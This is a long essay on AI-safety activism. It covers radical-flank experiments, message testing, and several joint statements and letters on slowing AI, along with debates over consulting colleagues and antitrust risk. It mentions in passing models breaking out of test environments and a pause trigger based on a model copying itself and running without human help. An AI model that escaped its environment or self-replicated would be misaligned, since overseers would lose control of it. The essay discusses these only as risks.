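*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its activists, for example, blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought such acts immoral and so identified less with the activists, even when they shared the activists' views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, liberals disapproved of protesters who blocked Donald Trump's supporters on their way to a rally. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, who mostly expected extreme action to win support.

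Two of those three researchers also worked on the radical flank experiments. The two sets of findings are compatible because the group that blocks the road loses supporters, while a different group may gain some.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that everyone in such experiments reads about the protest, whereas a real peaceful march may get no coverage. An extreme protest that wins over fewer people per article could still win more in total if it gets more coverage. Ozden founded Social Change Lab and used to work with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, so he is not neutral. He is right about coverage, but more of it helps the activists only if each article wins them at least a few supporters, and it hurts them if each article loses them supporters.

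Extreme tactics seem to hurt the wider cause less than they hurt the activists who use them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but not off the climate movement. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies, though its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

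### Telling the groups apart

A moderate group can gain from the contrast only if people know that it is a different group. Suppose a share s of the audience can't tell the two apart. The moderates lose l points of support among those people and gain g among everyone else, so they come out ahead only if

s < g / (g + l).

In the animal rights experiment, the moderates gained 0.24 points from the radicals' tactics, while the radicals lost 0.95. If people who confuse the groups blame the moderates as much as the radicals, the moderates lose more than they gain once about 20% of the audience is confused. If people blame them half as much, the threshold is about 34%. These figures are only a rough guide, since some participants may have confused the groups already.

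Most British adults can probably tell Just Stop Oil from Friends of the Earth, and 92% of those in the second M25 survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Few Americans could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI. Social Change Lab itself thinks the effect may work best in large movements with obvious factions. Simpson and colleagues expect it to shrink, or even become harmful, if opponents persuade the public that two groups are really one. People who call all the AI groups "doomers" are already doing this.

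Many people will hear only about the radicals, because radicals are more newsworthy. If people have never heard of a moderate group, it can't look reasonable to them by comparison.

### Op-eds, blockades and hunger strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide shutdown was a radical demand made by ordinary means, an op-ed in a mainstream magazine. In the experiments, such demands greatly reduced support for the group that made them and barely changed support for the moderates. If that holds for AI, the op-ed neither helped nor hurt the pause letter, and most of the harm fell on Yudkowsky and MIRI. But his proposal included airstrikes, which none of the demands in the experiments did. Readers who took it as a call to violence may have reacted as people do to violent tactics.

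Other campaigners have used more radical tactics. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and in 2025 a few activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the frontier labs. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day, "actually being annoying".

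A blockade resembles the protests in these studies, but a hunger strike may not. Feinberg and colleagues studied acts that seem to harm others or cause serious disruption, and a hunger striker mainly harms himself. Trazzi also wanted to pressure a company, an effect these studies did not measure. His strike could make a DeepMind researcher uncomfortable about going to work even if it persuaded no passers-by.

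PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, which gives outsiders an easy way to tell it from Stop AI. The commentator Anton Leicht still fears that a popular movement would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers, who worked on the M25 study, thinks extreme groups can help or hurt moderate ones, and that violence is especially likely to damage everyone's reputation. Her example of a helpful effect is Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then won policy changes, even though Insulate Britain thought its campaign had failed.

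### What researchers have tested on AI

No one seems to have published an experiment on AI protests, or on how a radical AI advocate affects trust in a moderate one. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal to study AI campaigning, Social Change Lab said there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people. Researchers have since tested which dangers make people want to act.

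In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each participant saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and their best result in any age group was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

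This method ranks messages well, but it can't show whether the lowest-ranked one persuades nobody or just fewer people than the others. Wording also affected the results, as one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. The three sentences about extinction are a small sample of the ways to talk about it. Several of the researchers work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, though that doesn't explain why people preferred one message to another.

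A larger British trial had a similar result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of all participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

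Focus groups suggest that the order of the argument may matter. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and leaving catastrophe until last. The firm says this order worked with all four groups, but focus groups are small and nobody in them heard a rival message.

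All three studies help a campaigner choose her message, but she has no control over what others say. A careful message about jobs may sound different to someone who has just read that everyone will die.

### An experiment on rival AI messages

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning participants to four groups. One would read a moderate message, such as a professor's case for independent audits. Another would read a radical one, such as a campaigner's demand for a permanent ban. A third would read both, and the fourth would read something unrelated. Everyone would rate their trust in each speaker they had read about, their general trust in people who warn about AI, and their support for audits.

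The radical's effect on the moderate is

trust in the professor after both messages − trust in the professor after hers alone.

A positive result would mean that the campaigner made the professor look better, and a negative result would mean that he discredited her. The other two groups would show whether hearing only from the campaigner lowers trust in the field.

If the effect were as large as in the climate experiment, researchers would need about 820 people per group, or 3,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect half that size would take four times as many people.

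The researchers should also vary the campaigner's demand separately from his methods, so that some participants read that he wrote an op-ed and others that he blocked the doors of a lab. *Out of the labs and into the streets* is a useful model because it varied both whether an environmental scientist endorsed a climate protest or joined it, and whether the protest was a legal march or civil disobedience. An AI version could replace the scientist with a lab employee.

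Some participants should read the second message a week after the first, which is closer to how people follow the news. Others should read an article that calls both speakers doomers, to test whether opponents can use that label to make an extreme voice hurt a moderate one it would otherwise help.

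## Would consulting others first have helped?

A professor who wants audits can't choose what a campaigner for a permanent ban will say, but she could ask to read his draft. Whether that would help depends on how a warning changes when many people have to agree on it. The organisers of three joint statements, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, agreed on the wording with others before publishing, and each statement attracted signatures partly because it left things out.

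### A sentence that asked for nothing

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, CAIS published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), CAIS first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached the big AI labs, where some employees signed.

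More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by its launch, including the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The pause letter had attracted few people from those companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledged that Meta's leaders had not signed the new statement.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list would dilute the message. He wanted people who disagreed about remedies to say together that the danger was serious. He said in KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* that many of them had been "silently speaking among each other". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble, which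 explained how hard it was to voice such concerns, was more than twice as long as the statement.

A joint statement can solve a problem that a lone author can't, which is that nobody wants to go first. Suppose a hundred researchers fear that AI might kill everyone, and each would say so publicly if fifty others did. None of them will start if they have to speak one at a time, but they could all sign a joint statement on the same day.

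The sentence did not explain how AI might kill people, how likely this was, or what anyone should do about it, so Altman could sign it without changing anything at OpenAI. He had already told senators that month that AI needed regulation, and he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency to oversee it. His signature was still useful to officials, who could now quote the people building the technology. The British government announced its AI summit the following month. But all three labs kept building more powerful models, and YouGov found no sign afterwards that the public had become more worried.

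### A prohibition without the labs

The Future of Life Institute published its Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it "safely and controllably".

The signatories had little else in common. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the actor Stephen Fry. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with Prince Harry. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. CAIS called the signatories the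 broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The organisers left out the hard parts of a prohibition, such as who would enforce it and who would decide whether scientists agreed. They also left out extinction, which their press release listed last among its concerns, after lost jobs, civil liberties and national security. People could therefore sign for very different reasons. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought superintelligent machines were immoral as well as dangerous, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and serve advertisements.

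Signatories described even this short text differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, but the institute's headline called it a prohibition. For a company that couldn't meet it, such a requirement would have almost the same effect as a prohibition.

The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated development under way at the time. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which would count undecided respondents as opponents. The 64% was already a good result, and someone outside the institute could have caught this quickly.

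The Future of Life Institute reported that the statement drew more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and coverage from Fox News to The Guardian. But no head of a leading lab signed it, and no lab stopped. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* said the statement had exposed how divided the field was. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban the following year, though MIRI had been asking for something similar for much longer.

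### A letter from inside the labs

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement published on 28 July 2026, said that AI companies might soon automate AI research. It said progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asked the US government to support an international effort to create that option.

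*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. An early tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, suggested that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and DeepMind. The employees who signed were unusually senior.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed it the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. According to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), Zuckerberg said that preaching doom and centralising control of AI was the greater danger.

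In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the letter won broad support because its drafters asked only for preparation, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out that AI might kill everyone. He thought they could not have said more without losing signatures. That is plausible but untested, because nobody circulated a blunter version.

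Nate Soares criticized the letter clause by clause for playing down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He objected most to the words "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He thought "address emerging risks" was the strongest of the letter's three reasons for gaining time, but suspected that readers would take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories privately meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought the ambiguity was worth it.

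The people who signed it disagreed widely about whether to slow or stop AI development. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to slow down to survive, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee who signed opposed stopping and looked forward to sharing the galaxy with many superintelligences. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause.

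The day after publication, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also just dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face, so the letter may have had little to do with his statement. Two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such letters work. One, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found them very useful, because officials who don't know whom to believe can point to a public statement when they act. The other thought a letter from employees works only when it pressures their own bosses, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated. That reader expected Washington to ignore this letter, as it had once ignored physicists who opposed nuclear weapons.

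### What lab leaders will sign

| Statement | What it asked for | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | An immediate halt of at least six months | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | All three |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | Amodei |

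The heads of the labs have signed only statements that left their companies free to keep developing AI. This pattern rests on just four statements, and circumstances changed between them. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, lab employees might have signed something stronger than they would have in 2023. But the pattern is unsurprising, because an executive who signs a demand for an immediate halt has to explain to investors why his own company hasn't stopped.

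An organiser therefore has to decide whose signatures matter more. Hendrycks wanted the labs' leaders to sign, so he left out any demand. The Future of Life Institute included a demand and lost the labs' leaders, but it got Bannon and Rice, who probably impress more voters than Hassabis does.

### Five things "consulting" can mean

When people complain that an author should have consulted the field, they may have any of these in mind:

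- **Checking facts.** The author asks someone who knows the subject whether a claim is true.
- **Testing wording.** The author asks a stranger to read the draft and say what it proposes.
- **Giving notice.** The author tells others what is coming and when, so that they can prepare a response.
- **Seeking consent.** The author asks the people whose reputation is at stake whether they agree, and is reluctant to publish if most of them don't.
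- **Granting a veto.** The author promises not to publish if any one of them objects.

Fact-checking, test readings and advance notice leave the decision with the author. They take a few days and carry some risk of a leak, as the Future of Life Institute found when somebody shared the pause letter early. Requiring consent or allowing vetoes gives other people power over the text. If five sensible people each hold a veto and judge independently, they can easily block more than half of the warnings that deserve publication.

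The three joint statements had the consent of their signatories, but nobody asked the others in the field who would share the consequences. A PauseAI organiser who thinks "pace" is a weasel word had no more say in the July letter than in Jacob Coxon's thread.

### The pause letter with better checks

The institute consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits before finalizing the pause letter. But most of the embarrassments at the launch came from a lack of checking. Two months later, CAIS showed how to prevent false signatures by verifying its signatories by email or personal contact. If the institute had written to Emily Bender, it would have learned that her paper did not support the claim it was cited for. Margaret Mitchell could have asked before publication what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

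Those corrections would have spared the institute several unfavorable news stories, but most of the critics would have remained. Bender and her colleagues would still have disliked the talk of powerful digital minds. Carl Shulman, a researcher who takes the danger of AI seriously, later explained that he hadn't signed because he thought an early pause had large political downsides and a small benefit. He would rather have asked for more safety research and for governments able to supervise the labs. Editing the letter could not have satisfied him, because its purpose was to ask for a pause.

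A different demand might have had wider support. In September 2023 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for a conditional pause. Governments would require developers to stop when a model reached a set level of danger, and let them continue only once they could show that the harm would not occur. One trigger might be a model that could do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and running without human help, with 80% reliability. Shah expected much less opposition because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

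If the institute had asked for a conditional pause, it might have won over more researchers at the labs, and it would have been harder to accuse of raising a false alarm when GPT-4's successors turned out to be harmless. But it might also have got far less attention. Shah himself admitted that a conditional pause was harder to explain, and guessed that a public campaign gets "about five words". The twelve members of the European Parliament who promised new rules in response to an alarming letter might not have felt obliged to answer a technical one.

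### The op-ed with another reader

There is no sign that anyone in AI policy commented on Eliezer Yudkowsky's op-ed before TIME published it. A stranger reading a draft could have asked who was supposed to destroy the data centre, and with what. Yudkowsky had good answers and gave them on Twitter within two days. If he had put them in the op-ed, Futurism would have found it harder to write a headline that suggested terrorism. He could not have prevented every reporting error, since VICE quoted the relevant passages and still misdescribed them.

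Giving notice might have helped the pause letter's organisers more. TIME published the op-ed the day after the letter's official launch, so reporters covered the two together. With a day's warning, the institute could have prepared an answer for reporters who asked whether it also wanted airstrikes. It might have asked Yudkowsky to wait a week, but he would have had good reason to refuse, since people were still talking about the letter he was responding to.

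Advice on style would not have prevented the laughter at the White House, because the reporters were laughing at Yudkowsky's main claim. An adviser also could not have reconciled his view of the danger with other people's. One critic wrote that the best strategy looks very different to someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% or even 50%. Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. An op-ed acceptable to both would not have expressed what either of them thought. If Yudkowsky had needed the critic's consent, he would certainly have had to cut the reference to an airstrike, and perhaps the call for a shutdown too.

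### The thread with an adviser

Nobody has shown that the researchers who knew of Coxon's plan helped with the text. A fact-checker would have found little to correct, since his colleagues called his account broadly accurate.

If Coxon had consulted others first, he could have replaced "by the end of the decade" with a probability like Evan Hubinger's, which people couldn't mock as a failed prediction in January 2031. That change might also have led fewer people to share the thread.

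Asking Hubinger first would have forced him to either hide or report a colleague's plan to denounce their employer. His reply was also more convincing because it looked spontaneous. President Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), and a resignation letter edited by six nonprofit campaign groups would have helped him make that case.

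The remaining disagreement was over what Anthropic should do. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the thread at 169 million views by 13 September and quoted Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The two men could have spent a month on a joint text and still disagreed about whether it should.

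Amodei published an essay on 12 September, four days after the thread, urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. This went further than the letter he had signed in July. Coxon may have pressured him into publishing it, but Amodei had already said publicly that the world needed a way to slow down, so perhaps he only published sooner because of the thread.

### The case for holding back

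Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wanted AI development to go more slowly but feared that campaigning would lead people who thought the technical problem was hopeless to turn against the researchers most likely to solve it, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. He asked campaigners to think about the habits they were spreading, but did not ask them to stop. A reader replied that the opposite story was just as plausible, with researchers making steady progress too slowly while campaigners raised billions, as they did for clean energy. Ngo accepted that climate activists had done this, but doubted that money would speed up alignment research as much, because it is harder to tell which alignment research works.

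Shah's objection to public pressure was more specific. He was happy for people to lobby officials and persuade staff at the labs, and he cited the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement as proof that this worked. A public campaign would add political will, which he called a huge advantage. But he expected the public to demand something crude, and companies to respond by putting appearances ahead of useful safety work. In the extreme case, a lab might replace its safety researchers with a compliance department. Governments might do the equivalent of banning plastic straws, or the subject might become so controversial that Congress could not act.

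Shah works at a lab, so he can see how companies respond to pressure, but he also has an interest in their being left alone. The public's views have turned out to be less crude than he feared. In Quinnipiac's September poll, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop work until its safety could be evaluated, and even the second option is close to a conditional pause, although respondents were choosing from options the pollsters wrote. His fear of deadlock has more support, since Congress still had not passed a law by December, but Congress is also slow on subjects that nobody campaigns about.

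### The case for speaking plainly

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a member repeated Shulman's view that society may get only one chance at a pause and should save it until AI is speeding up its own development. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied that anyone who wants a pause at any time has "to start asking now", and that the idea becomes more popular as people get used to it. She accused the member of waiting for permission from Shulman or anyone else as an excuse for doing nothing.

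This was unfair to the member, who had not given a view, and a moderator asked her to step back from the discussion. But she was right about how long politics takes. The pause letter came out more than three years before senators of both parties began talking about extinction, and a campaign that had waited for the perfect moment would have had no allies when that moment came. The other member suggested campaigning now for a pause that would start later, at an agreed trigger, which was a reasonable compromise.

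Another complaint is that the field already defers too much. One participant in a LessWrong discussion described people in AI policy as obsessed with avoiding gaffes. In this account, they believe that honesty is almost never rewarded, so they work out what respectable people are prepared to hear and say very slightly more. They hold back without being told to, because each can imagine what the others would think. If consulted about a blunt op-ed, such colleagues would give the same advice whether or not it was any good.

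Staff at the labs face something closer to a real veto. In a 2025 discussion of whether safety researchers should take public stances, a Google DeepMind researcher said that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them to be careful, and that press officers often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He added that an employee who causes a bad headline will probably not get permission again. He thought these limits were normal and worth accepting because he could do more good inside the company, but he admitted that people who heard his interviews might draw the wrong conclusions about what he believed.

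His opponent in that discussion, who had written a book in favour of a halt, found this disturbing because officials look to the labs for signs of danger, and if the researchers sound cheerful, officials will conclude there is nothing to worry about. He suggested that whenever researchers spoke in public, they mention in passing that the race was reckless and the world would be better off stopping it. He thought a dozen respected people at one lab could make this acceptable to say, and that anyone whose employer forbade it should resign and give that as the reason.

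The DeepMind researcher doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter, since Hinton had already done so and many lab employees sincerely disagreed. Several employees voiced their disagreement in the same discussion. One at OpenAI opposed a pause but would "happily support" an advance ban on dangerous superintelligence, while someone who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable favoured a decades-long moratorium.

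Coxon's resignation a year later was a partial test. It reached far more people than the DeepMind researcher would have expected, and Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported much of it while working at Anthropic. But Hubinger had said alarming things before, so Anthropic may just be more tolerant than other companies.

The two sides disagree less about consultation than they seem to. An author can ask others whether her facts are right and her meaning is clear, and still publish exactly what she believes. She gives up candour only if she lets colleagues decide whether her belief is respectable enough to print.

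### When competitors agree

Companies run a legal risk when they consult one another about slowing down. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all responded in agreement on the day Amodei published his essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of consensus among the labs. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California.

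The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories described the competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

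Amodei had anticipated the problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. At least one signatory of the July letter, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, had also warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues.

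The accusation may fail, because four executives can praise the same idea on the same day without having agreed to do anything. A court would have to decide whether they had. But even a weak lawsuit costs money and makes lawyers cautious. The plaintiffs' own lawyer, Nick Rowley, acknowledges the danger, saying that AI "could kill us all" if society leaves safety to private deals between powerful companies.

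The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. But the labs say competition prevents any of them from slowing down alone, and Trump has rejected their calls for regulation.

CAIS and PauseAI don't sell competing products, so they can show each other drafts without this worry. Lab employees are less free to do this. If company lawyers tell them to stop discussing joint letters with people at rival labs, those who want to warn the public will have to do it the way Coxon did.
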